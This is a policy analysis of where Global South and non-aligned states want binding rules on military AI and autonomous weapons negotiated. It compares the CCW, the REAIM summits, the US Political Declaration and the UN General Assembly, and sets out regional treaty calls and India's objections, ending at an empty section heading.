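# Global South and non-aligned states on where the rules for military AI should be made

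## The forums that discuss military AI and who takes part in them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence data, plan supplies, steer drones and pick out possible targets. No treaty in force deals specifically with any of these uses. Governments have discussed one part of the field, autonomous weapons, in Geneva since 2014. Since 2023 they have also addressed military AI at summits hosted by individual governments, in a declaration that the United States drafted, and in the United Nations General Assembly. These forums differ in who may take part, which uses of AI they cover, how they reach decisions and how binding their texts are.

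Many developing states want all states to negotiate legally binding rules for military AI together. The legal form of the rules is a separate question from which forum should make them, and both are separate from whether the forum these states prefer can produce rules.

### Basic terms

"Global South" is a loose political label for the developing states of Latin America, the Caribbean, Africa, Asia and the Pacific. These states do not vote as a bloc, and they disagree about military AI. The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) is an organised group of more than 120 mostly developing states that issues joint positions at the UN. The two groups only partly overlap. Brazil and Mexico belong to the Global South but are only observers in the NAM, while wealthy Singapore is a full member. China calls itself a developing country, but it is better counted separately because it is a leading power in military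 AI.

A common working definition of autonomous weapons systems is weapons that select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention, but states have not agreed on a definition, and the choice matters for the law. In 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, urged the Ministry of Defence to define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons. Ministers refused, objecting in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) that participants in the debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems.

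Military AI is a much wider category than autonomous weapons, covering every use of AI by armed forces. The UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023) gives the examples of running supply chains and processing large quantities of intelligence data. The difference is clearest in decision support. If a program ranks possible targets and an officer approves each strike, the program may influence who is killed. The weapon is still not autonomous under the working definition, because a person orders the attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore fail to cover such programs. Lord Lisvane, who chaired the Lords committee, cited reports that Israel was using AI to identify targets in Gaza when he opened the debate recorded in the House of Lords' *Friday 19th April 2024* (2024).

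Not every autonomous weapon depends on modern AI. In the same debate, Lord Hamilton described Phalanx, a gun on most major Royal Navy ships that, in automatic mode, identifies incoming targets and fires at them. Ships carried such guns decades before the current generation of AI.

Many states want a treaty or protocol that legally requires the states that join it to keep "meaningful human control", meaning that a person understands and decides on the use of force. A political declaration is not legally binding, so a state can publicly endorse one and later ignore it without breaking the law.

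### The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park

The best-known series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's introduction to the meeting, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), set out plans for "a small number of countries" and about 100 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories from the Global South were Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. China and the United States also signed. The declaration is a political commitment to cooperate on research and on understanding risk, and it creates no legal duties.

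The summit left military AI out by design. It covered "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, and the organisers concentrated on the dangers that people would misuse these models, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and that humans would lose control of them. Eight weeks beforehand, James Cartlidge, then the minister for defence procurement, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that the summit "does not include defence" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Lord Lisvane made the same observation after the event. The declaration contains no reference to military uses.

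Later hosts kept to civilian AI in the main programme. South Korea held the next summit in May 2024, France followed in February 2025, and India brought the series to the Global South in February 2026. The New Delhi programme had seven themes, including skills, social inclusion, science and access to computing power, but defence was not among them. France came closest to making an exception when it opened a declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons on the margins of the Paris summit, but the declaration was not part of the summit's main statement.

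### The REAIM summits

Military AI has its own summit series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023. South Korea held the second in Seoul in September 2024. It is easily confused with the civilian AI summit that South Korea had hosted there four months earlier. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026.

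REAIM covers AI across the whole military domain. At regional meetings before the 2026 summit, participants worked through how an army should buy electronic warfare equipment, swarms of uncrewed reconnaissance craft and decision-support software, none of which has to be an autonomous weapon. The Latin American and Caribbean meeting also covered policing, border security and organised crime, because those are the region's pressing security problems.

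The summit hosts decide whom to invite. Officials, companies, academics and civil society groups all attend, which sets the summits apart from most arms control meetings. The host government drafts the outcome document and consults other governments on it, and each state then chooses whether to endorse it. There is no vote, and a state that dislikes the text cannot block it. The document is not legally binding.

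In the opening paragraph of the A Coruña document, REAIM (2026), the endorsing states affirmed that responsible military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security". They named better protection of civilians as one possible benefit and also acknowledged risks. The Hague text, REAIM (2023), called for exchanges that would let all states, "especially developing countries", share in the opportunities and deal with the challenges.

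Southern governments have helped run the process as well as attend it. Kenya and Singapore co-hosted the Seoul summit with the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024). A round of five regional consultations preceded each of the last two summits. Yasmin Afina reports on the 2025 round in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, which facilitated the consultations. Pakistan co-hosted the meeting for West Asia and the Middle East in Islamabad, and Kenya co-hosted the African meeting in Nairobi.

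Published counts of endorsements vary, mostly because people counted on different days. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) listed 57 endorsers for 2023, including Palestine, which is not a full UN member. The Dutch foreign minister gave a higher figure, "more than 60", in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (Hoekstra, 2023). The list is safer to use because anyone can count the names on it. The attendance figure of about 2,000 comes from the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023).

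The total of 61 for Seoul comes from *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a press report carried by the South Korean portal Daum, which also gives the foreign ministry's attendance figures. It fits the "about 60" that Reuters reported the same day. For A Coruña, *35 nations back military AI principles at REAIM Spain summit* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, puts the first count at 35 of 85 participating countries. The list stayed open afterwards, and the undated version published by the host, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, as *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. Totals between 35 and 45 were probably counted while the list was still growing.

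| Summit | Outcome document | Attendance | Endorsements | Source for endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 15–16 February 2023 | Call to Action | About 2,000 delegates | 57 (16 February 2023) | Government of the Netherlands |
| Seoul, 9–10 September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 1,952 participants from 96 countries | 61 (10 September 2024) | Daum |
| A Coruña, 4–5 February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 countries | 35 at the close; 45 later (undated list) | Particle News; Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs |

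China and the United States, the two largest military powers, both endorsed the 2023 text. In 2024 the United States endorsed the blueprint but China did not, as Joyce Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* (2024). Neither country is on the Spanish list.

Support from Southern states has been limited and inconsistent. Only four appear on both the Dutch and the Spanish lists: Chile, Ecuador, Morocco and Singapore. El Salvador, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda and Zimbabwe are among those on the Dutch list but not the Spanish one, and the reverse is true of Ghana, Kenya, Pakistan, Panama, the Philippines and Senegal. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa are on neither. States that do not endorse a text can still take part in the discussions. Afina found that many states that had declined to endorse the Seoul text kept attending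 the regional consultations, and their reasons for declining ranged from the substance of the text to the lack of a national policy on military AI.

### The US Political Declaration

At the Hague summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, while China recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* (2023).

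The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers military AI broadly, including autonomous functions in weapons. The United States wrote it and revised it in November 2023 after talks with other governments. Any state may endorse it, and nearly sixty had done so by late 2024. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to review new systems for legality, train the people who use them, test them throughout their working life and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They meet to compare how they carry out these promises. The declaration is not legally binding and sets up no body to check compliance.

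### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The longest-running talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty concluded in Geneva in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention sets out general rules, and separate protocols cover particular weapons, so members can add a protocol when a new weapon appears. In 1995 they added one that bans laser weapons designed to blind.

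The convention has 128 parties, including the main military powers, among them the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. About a third of UN members are not parties, but they may attend as observers. Civil society groups may also follow the meetings.

The talks on military AI under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons cover only lethal autonomous weapons, which excludes most military uses of AI. A group of governmental experts has met on the subject since 2017. In 2023 the convention's parties asked the group to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding, and to finish in time for the review conference in November 2026.

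The CCW can produce legally binding rules, which summits cannot, but a new protocol would bind only the states that accept it. The CCW also works by consensus, so any one state party can block a decision.

### The General Assembly and its First Committee

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, and each has one vote. The Assembly's First Committee, which also includes every member, deals with disarmament and international security. The committee votes on draft resolutions and sends those that pass to the full Assembly. No state has a veto in either body. Most Assembly resolutions are recommendations that governments are not obliged to follow, but the Assembly can call a conference to negotiate a treaty. It did so for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states adopted in 2017.

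The First Committee of the UN General Assembly deals with autonomous weapons and with military AI as a whole. In December 2024 it sent the Assembly Resolution 79/239, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), in which the Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. By then the Assembly had also begun to pass separate resolutions on autonomous weapons.

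A forum with universal membership will not necessarily discuss military AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), set up two AI bodies that are universal in design, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. One of the two co-chairs of the panel and of each dialogue must come from a developing country. But the resolution limits both bodies to "the non-military domain".

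The UN General Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote, so no member, Northern or Southern, took any opposition as far as a vote. Every government can take part in the resulting dialogue, but the dialogue excludes military AI. A government that wants the whole UN membership to discuss it has to raise it in the First Committee instead.

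## The case for a binding treaty, as the regional conferences put it

### The Belén Communiqué

On 23 and 24 February 2023, Costa Rica hosted the first regional meeting of governments on autonomous weapons in Belén, near San José. Its vice minister for multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, had told an earlier meeting, "We cannot wait any longer" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The delegates adopted the Belén Communiqué, and West African governments took note of it in a text of their own the following year.

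Published counts of the states behind the communiqué differ. A New Zealand campaign group, in Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023), credits it to 33 Latin American and Caribbean states but lists only 29 as taking part. The region has 33 independent states, so the higher figure probably counts all of them. Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua and Saint Kitts and Nevis are not on the attendance list, and it is unclear whether they endorsed the communiqué some other way. Human Rights Watch's figure of "more than 30" is the safest.

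In the Just Security article *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch quote the main clauses. The governments called it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control", to prevent the further dehumanisation of war and to ensure that individuals and states answer for what they do. If no person decides on an attack, a court may struggle to find anyone responsible for it. The governments also wanted to respond by "developing and strengthening the international legal framework", which puts them at odds with states that consider existing law sufficient.

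Their central commitment was to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument", with both prohibitions and regulations. Most supporters of a treaty want the same two-part design, which would ban weapons that by their nature leave no room for meaningful human control and allow other weapons with autonomous functions under conditions.

The governments agreed that they needed to address the issue in the CCW and in "other multilateral fora", but they did not choose a forum for these negotiations. Some delegations, including Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago, were open to action in the General Assembly or the UN Human Rights Council. Some campaigners thought the communiqué went further, and Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) welcomed a "decision to work in alternative forums"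 beyond the CCW. The British disarmament group Article 36 read the communiqué more accurately in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023). It found no specific roadmap in the text, but thought that the communiqué made work outside the CCW normal and brought in Caribbean states that had no representation there.

The Belén conference in Costa Rica took place a week after the first REAIM summit and the launch of the US declaration. It was not a reply to the Bletchley summit, which came eight months later. In their Just Security article, Docherty and Wareham contrasted Belén with the Dutch and US texts, objecting that those texts accept the continued development of autonomous weapons as long as it complies with existing law. Governments were not so clearly divided, since Chile, Ecuador and El Salvador had endorsed the Dutch text and still took part in the Belén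 conference.

A month after Belén, the Ibero-American Summit issued its *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023), in which the leaders of the Ibero-American countries, including Spain and Portugal, said they were echoing the Belén conference. They too promised to promote the negotiation of a binding instrument, but left out the word "urgent". They proposed to continue discussions in the CCW and other multilateral forums, and noted that a group of states had already put forward a draft protocol in Geneva. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Organization of American States, the Central American Integration System and the Central American Parliament issued further texts later that year.

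### The Caribbean and West African texts

At a conference in Port of Spain on 5 and 6 September 2023, the member states of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) went further than Belén by calling for a treaty with two separate bans. One would cover unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, and the other would cover weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons". Regulations would apply to everything else. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty and helped to organise the conference, published the wording in its article *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023).

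The ban on targeting people would apply however well the weapon worked. A drone that reliably recognised and attacked human figures would be illegal, while a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would only be regulated. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) also recommended banning systems that target humans directly, so the Caribbean states have an influential ally on this point.

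CARICOM's agency for crime and security hosted the conference, and the declaration reflects its concerns. The member states wanted the treaty to deal with the diversion of weapons to armed groups and terrorists, and with "law enforcement and border security" (CARICOM, 2023). They thought the global discussion had focused too much on war. International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, while human rights law governs the use of force by police in peacetime, so a treaty confined to the laws of war would miss much of what worries the Caribbean. CARICOM was also more specific than the Belén governments about where to take the matter, encouraging work in the General Assembly and "other inclusive multilateral forums".

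In April 2024, representatives of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) met in Freetown, Sierra Leone. Their *Communiqué of the Regional Conference* (ECOWAS, 2024) starts from the region's experience of armed conflict and terrorism, "exacerbated by the inadequate international regulation of arms traffic". The representatives feared that autonomous weapons would become easy to copy and trade, and that criminal networks and armed groups would get hold of them. An arms race could follow and undo the region's efforts to build peace through economic and political integration.

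The Freetown delegates expected AI to support growth if countries developed and shared it fairly, and to deepen existing inequalities if they did not. Like the Belén governments, they committed to urgently negotiating a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, and they did not specify a forum. They also agreed to keep working towards a common regional position, which suggests that they did not yet have a complete one. Mali, which was leaving ECOWAS when the conference met, had been one of five states to vote against the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee in 2023, while 164 voted in favour, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*.

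### How far the support extends

African states had asked for a treaty well before Freetown. The ECOWAS delegates recalled that in 2021 the African Group had asked the expert group in Geneva for a new binding instrument, with prohibitions and regulations to ensure meaningful human control. Docherty and Wareham noted in Just Security that the NAM has promoted the same goal.

A joint NAM position is weak evidence of what each member will do. India, for example, belongs to the movement but has resisted a treaty. The movement has also struggled to use its position in Geneva, where the CCW's parties had set aside the presidency of the November 2026 review conference for a NAM candidate. The group "was not in the position to present a candidate", according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, 2026), and a Swiss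 ambassador took the post instead.

In Southeast Asia, the Philippines has been among the more active supporters of a binding treaty. It sent observers to the Costa Rica conference and later hosted one in Manila. In its *SKR Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots credits the Manila conference and several others with building support for a treaty. The coalition also recorded that the Philippines co-sponsored a UN resolution on autonomous weapons alongside Caribbean and European states. In 2026 the Philippines endorsed the REAIM text from A Coruña, so its government evidently sees no contradiction between endorsing that text and supporting a treaty.

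Estimates of total support depend on the question asked. CARICOM cited over 90 states in 2023, and the campaign put the number above 115 in its 2024 submission. In November 2026 Reuters reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules within a short timeframe, in a story The News International ran as *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Wanting rules soon is a more demanding position than supporting a treaty in principle, so the lower figure does not show that support has fallen.

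In 2024 the UN Secretary-General received 58 written submissions from states or groups of states, a smaller sample. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* reports that the campaign counted 47 of them as favouring some form of prohibition or regulation, which is a broader position than support for a treaty. On any of these counts the supporters include many European governments, so the dispute over legal form does not divide neatly into North and South.

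### From vulnerability to law

The argument in the regional texts seems to run roughly as follows. These states expect autonomous weapons to turn up in their own conflicts or in the hands of smugglers and gangs, and they cannot match the countries that build the weapons. Voluntary principles restrain only the governments that choose to follow them, so weaker states need law.

The conferences' warnings of harm are forecasts. Sir Ronald Sanders, who addressed the CARICOM conference, called autonomous weapons "a clear and present danger to the Caribbean". The Freetown delegates were more careful. They cited no case of such a weapon in West Africa and wrote only that the weapons "may become" easy to copy. They reasoned from what happened with conventional arms, which is a sensible guide, since armed groups have long obtained weapons made for armies.

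The claim that these states cannot keep up is true of most of them. Docherty and Wareham's examples of countries investing heavily in military AI and related technologies include India and Iran, but no Latin American, Caribbean or African state. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the fear that these weapons are easy to copy. If a criminal network can build an autonomous drone, a West African army probably can too. A better argument is that poorer states would rather not pay for such a race, and would gain little security from it if their neighbours and local armed groups joined in. Governments without these weapons also give up very little by banning them, and the value of a treaty depends heavily on states that would give up more by joining.

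Like voluntary principles, treaties apply only to the states that join them, and members can usually leave. Olivia Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in March 2026 that several European countries had recently withdrawn from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because of the threat from Russia. But a treaty goes further than voluntary principles because a member that ignores its obligations breaks the law, and a member that wants to be free of them has to withdraw openly.

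Some states also follow part of a treaty they have not joined. India has never joined the landmine treaty, but it told the First Committee in November 2025 that it had a moratorium on exporting such mines and regularly attended the treaty's meetings as an observer (India 2025). A state can therefore stay out of a treaty without rejecting everything in it, although this example does not show that the treaty caused the moratorium.

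Trafficking is the hardest problem for the Southern argument for a treaty. Armed groups do not sign treaties, so any protection has to come from the states that make, export and guard the weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel all opposed binding rules in November 2026, according to The News International. Without those three states, a treaty could still bind its members' own armies and police and oblige members to stop transfers through their territory. It would not prevent states outside it from using the weapons or selling them to each other. The Southern argument is therefore much weaker if the main producers do not join.

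Supporters know this and would go ahead anyway. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued in an August paper that if some states refuse to take part, those that "still value international law" must negotiate without them.

### India's case against a treaty now

India voted against the First Committee resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, abstained in 2024, and voted in favour in 2025.

India's reasons have changed much less. Explaining its 2024 vote, India (2024) said that the CCW was the right forum and that parallel processes would duplicate the CCW's work. It wanted common definitions first and objected to "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement". In 2025 it thanked the resolution's sponsors for accommodating its concerns, restated its preference for the CCW, and repeated the expert group's instruction not to prejudge the nature of any instrument.

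The resolution had also moved closer to India's position, so India's vote in favour did not amount to support for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots complained that the 2025 text did not mandate further informal consultations and only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges".

India also opposed a paragraph on human rights law in 2024 and abstained on one in 2025, both times arguing that the subject lies outside the First Committee's remit. This conflicts directly with the position of CARICOM, whose concerns about policing and borders depend on human rights law.

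MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates* makes a longer case against a treaty now. MP-IDSA is a defence research institute in New Delhi funded by the Indian defence ministry, so the paper is a good guide to official thinking, though it is not government policy. It first argues that humanitarian law judges a weapon by its effects rather than the technology inside it. The CCW protocol on blinding lasers, for example, prohibits a use that destroys eyesight but does not ban other military lasers. The paper adds that autonomy might even spare civilians if it makes weapons more precise. It also warns that a treaty now would stigmatise technology that is still developing and has many civilian uses.

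The security argument is stronger. India borders two nuclear-armed rivals, China and Pakistan, and China is investing heavily in military autonomy. MP-IDSA fears a legal framework that would lock in the advantage of countries already ahead. India stayed out of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the terms discriminatory, and the institute applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. It adds that the main users of a weapon often stay out of treaties against it, so a new one might have little effect. It would prefer a political declaration based on the eleven guiding principles that CCW members agreed in 2019.

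India and the Caribbean states share a characteristically Southern fear of rules that favour strong states. The Caribbean governments see the danger in having no binding law, while MP-IDSA worries that such a law would arrive before India has caught up. Their circumstances explain much of the difference, since India has a large defence industry and could realistically build these weapons.

Treaty supporters have good answers to some of these objections. In a Spanish-language advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) responds to the worry about stigma by saying that the aim is to prevent the use of the most unacceptable weapons, not to ban them all. It argues that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns and reduce their legal risks. The complaint about definitions has also lost force. In September 2026, the CCW expert group adopted by consensus a report that includes a characterisation of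 lethal autonomous weapons, according to its chair's remarks in the UN transcript of a later session of the preparatory meeting. States may still disagree about the details, but they now have an agreed text to start from.

They have no comparable answer on China. Telling willing states to go ahead without the others gives India no reason to join them. MP-IDSA suggests that India accepted the conventions on chemical and biological weapons because they impose universal and verified bans, though the biological weapons convention has no verification system. But a treaty on military AI would be unusually difficult to verify. A software change could let a drone act without waiting for a person's approval, and an inspector looking at the aircraft might see no difference.

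Pakistan has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. MP-IDSA lists Pakistan among roughly 30 states that favour a complete ban. Such lists should be read with some caution, because this one also includes China, which the Arms Control Association places among the states that oppose a treaty or are undecided. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners who follow the Geneva talks, offers better evidence. It lists Pakistan, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and several European states as supporters of a joint call. The campaigners wanted the expert group to heed that call as a step towards binding rules.

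Pakistan has a smaller economy than India, which probably makes limits on both countries attractive to it. But neither country has joined the landmine treaty, and Pakistan might well decline to join a treaty on autonomous weapons if India stayed out.

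## Objections to summits held outside the UN, and the replies

Pakistan supports a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, yet it co-hosted a REAIM meeting in June 2025 and later endorsed the text from the A Coruña summit. Many Southern governments similarly keep attending the summits while objecting to how the hosts run them or to what the texts contain.

### Two sources on what governments think

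The fullest account of the objections is Afina's report on the regional consultations, which the hosts held between May and December 2025. Officials at the consultations explained why their governments had or had not endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts.

South Korea and Spain, both summit hosts, paid for the study. Neither gained from publishing criticism, so the study's criticism is more credible than its praise. Afina sometimes links a view to a region but does not name the states that held it or say how many "a number of states" means. The officials who took part had also accepted an invitation, so the study probably misses governments that want nothing to do with REAIM.

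Views attributed to named states appear in the replies that governments sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2025, when the General Assembly asked for opinions on military AI. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) contains replies from the 31 states that met the April deadline. Eleven are from the Global South, including Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Egypt is the only African state among them, and Brazil and Kenya are absent.

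### Invitations, drafts and staff

A few governments at the consultations wanted to know how the hosts decide whom to invite. Some participants also noted that certain states were absent. Hosts sometimes sent separate invitations to different ministries of the same government, which created tension between those ministries.

A few governments commented on the 2024 text, the Blueprint for Action, in online meetings before the Seoul summit and appreciated the chance. A few others told Afina that they first saw it at the summit. A late draft is a serious obstacle for a government that needs several ministries to approve an endorsement, and some governments had no ministry clearly in charge of military AI. Participants also acknowledged that a host may struggle to reconcile too many comments. The host of a REAIM summit decides which comments to accept, whereas states in a UN negotiation argue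 over disputed wording with one another.

Participants also complained about visas and the reliance on English. Spain hosted the 2026 summit, and its Foreign Ministry's *Entry requirements for Spain* advised people to apply for visas at least four weeks ahead and warned that they could not get one on arrival. These are ordinary rules, and many delegates need visas for New York and Geneva too. But unlike a summit that moves from country to country, the UN meets in cities where most governments have permanent missions with resident diplomats, and its formal meetings have interpreters for six languages.

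A more serious objection is that some governments lack the staff and money for more meetings. Some said they could not follow every process properly and would give priority to the First Committee. An extra summit takes up a much larger share of a small foreign ministry's staff and budget than of a big one's, although small delegations are stretched at the UN as well. Some governments were also uneasy that talks outside the UN might shape national positions and international commitments. A state that missed the summits could then arrive at the UN to find that others had already settled on the main ideas.

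Several participants saw REAIM as Western-led, and some of them feared double standards. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain are all military allies of the United States, so the impression has some basis. The usual reply is that Kenya, Pakistan and Singapore have shared the work as co-hosts. This only partly answers the objection, because co-hosting a consultation does not give a government control of the final text.

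Latin America had a smaller role in 2025 than in 2024. In June 2024 Chile hosted the regional meeting, which it organised with Costa Rica, and officials from twelve Latin American and Caribbean states attended. In 2025 Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands ran the meeting themselves, in New York and online, eight weeks before the A Coruña summit. That left little time for the region's comments to affect the text.

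The summits' clearest advantage is that companies attend. Southern states generally see themselves as buyers of military AI, and participants wanted guidance on what to demand from suppliers. They valued the chance to question the people who build the systems. The evidence on military participation is more mixed. Participants welcomed having defence ministries there alongside foreign ministries, but many felt that the defence sector had been left out in recent years.

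### Bletchley and the 118 countries

The best-known figure on exclusion from AI governance concerns civilian AI. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that were party to none of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. The seven included the Bletchley Declaration, the ministerial declaration from Seoul's civilian AI summit in May 2024, and principles from the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They did not include REAIM or the US declaration on military AI, so a country can be one of the 118 and still have endorsed a REAIM text. The figure supports the general complaint that small groups of countries write AI rules, but it does not measure who takes part in talks on military AI.

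Criticism of the Bletchley summit had little to do with armed forces. Before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts complained in an open letter to the British prime minister that it sidelined the people most affected by AI. Their examples were civilian, such as workers being fired by algorithm and predictive policing.

Governments were less specific. In the 2025 report, the UN listed Bletchley, REAIM and the US declaration among the initiatives that states had mentioned, and recorded a concern that the outcomes of these initiatives did not reflect the views of all the states concerned. The UN did not attribute this concern to any state or direct it at any one initiative, so the concern is weak evidence of a complaint about Bletchley. Chile cited its attendance at Bletchley as a sign of its commitment to ethical AI.

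### The AI divide and voluntary texts

Some participants in the consultations thought that the first two REAIM texts paid too little attention to the gap between states that can build military AI and states that cannot. The endorsing states did address it at A Coruña, proposing regional centres of excellence, exchanges of good practice and technology cooperation, "recognizing existing asymmetries" (REAIM). But none of the text's 28 paragraphs includes a budget or a deadline, so poorer states have no specific promise to hold the hosts to. *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), from the Singaporean think tank RSIS, had already identified this weakness in the 2024 text, arguing that the blueprint would achieve little unless countries committed resources to it.

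Participants also expected states to apply a voluntary text unevenly and at their own discretion. They noted that the texts do not set different expectations for states with and without advanced AI. A country with a large programme of AI-enabled weapons receives much the same recommendations as a country with none, although it has far more to change.

South Korea answered the objection about legal form in its reply to the Secretary-General, saying that binding instruments are premature until states share an understanding of what responsible military AI is. El Salvador, which endorsed the 2023 REAIM text, made a similar argument even though it wants binding law eventually. It told the United Nations that the technology is moving faster than international law, so it would start with standards of responsible behaviour and build legal commitments on them.

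This sequence is reasonable if the second step follows. In 2024 the endorsing states committed to more discussion, including through "international normative frameworks", but they did not commit to negotiating a treaty in any of the three REAIM texts. Governments that want a treaty have no assurance that the summits will lead to one.

### The dispute over "responsible" AI

Some governments object to the idea of "responsible" military AI in REAIM's name. Afina describes a fundamental split among states. Some think international talks should not encourage the use of lethal force, and want to focus on stopping AI from making weapons more lethal. Others consider it responsible to adopt AI, given how wars are now fought, as long as armed forces comply with international law.

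Mexico told the United Nations that, without clear international law, the word "responsible" should not imply "tacit endorsement" of autonomous military capabilities. It wanted the word tied to legality and accountability. Iran rejected the term as too abstract and open to political misuse, and proposed "peaceful application" instead. But India said it was committed to responsible use, and Chile and Peru used the term without objection, so the dispute over the term is not between North and South.

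The summit texts give Mexico's worry some support. In the first, REAIM (2023), the endorsing states recognised that failing to adopt AI in time "may result in a military disadvantage", though they also warned that adopting it too early could cause inadvertent harm. A government that wants to slow the spread of military AI could reasonably hesitate to endorse a document that treats delay as a risk.

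The A Coruña text partly meets Mexico's demand, though Mexico has not endorsed it. The endorsing states agreed that legal and ethical responsibility rests with states and individuals "rather than machines and algorithms". They also wanted decision-support programs to assist human judgement, not replace it. But they let the "nature and degree" of human involvement depend on the circumstances. Some participants in the consultations had asked for a clear account of which forms of human involvement are necessary and which are unacceptable.

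### Nuclear weapons in the Seoul text

Several Latin American and Caribbean governments objected to a passage on nuclear weapons in the 2024 blueprint. In that passage, reproduced in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), the endorsing states called it crucial to keep human control over all actions critical to "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Latin America and the Caribbean form a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and many states there support the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Officials from the objecting governments feared that such language could legitimise the weapons, and the passage does treat their use as something a sovereign state may decide on.

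The defence of the passage is that requesting a limit from nuclear powers does not mean accepting their arsenals. The sentence containing the request also preserves "the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". Chile repeated the passage almost word for word in its submission to the UN, and Peru endorsed the blueprint. Indonesia, which regards any use of nuclear weapons as illegal, also asked nuclear-armed states to keep meaningful human control until they disarm. Officials from other regions thought REAIM could usefully do more on the subject.

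Most Latin American governments did not endorse the A Coruña text, even though it dropped the nuclear passage. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists only Chile, Ecuador and Panama as endorsers from the region. Peru, which had accepted the nuclear language in 2024, is not listed. The passage was probably an obstacle for some governments, but most must have had other reasons for not endorsing the text in 2026.

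### Southern endorsers and their reasons

Ten of the 45 states on the Spanish list are from the Global South: three in Latin America, four in Africa and three in Asia. Chile has endorsed all three REAIM texts. Kenya also endorsed the 2024 text, according to Kenyan Foreign Policy's *Kenya Backs ‘Blueprint’ for AI Use in Military* (2024).

Governments may decline to endorse for practical as well as political reasons. Those that already had a national policy on AI told Afina that this made it easier to endorse. Some without one wanted to finish their own strategy first. Others worried that a new official might not know what a predecessor had agreed to, because officials change posts often and REAIM had no permanent contact point. The number of endorsements therefore partly reflects how ready governments are to take a position. Many that declined still attend the summits.

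African participants welcomed REAIM's attention to armed groups obtaining AI, a danger that West African governments had raised in Freetown. They also credited REAIM with practical results. Many African strategies that cover military AI appeared in 2024 and 2025, and participants saw this as a sign that the 2024 consultations had raised awareness. The timing is consistent with this, but governments around the world were writing AI strategies in those years, and Afina does not compare countries that took part with countries that did not. Still, the participants know what prompted work in their ministries, and their testimony suggests that the summits can help a government prepare even if it never endorses a text.

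### What Southern governments want from the UN

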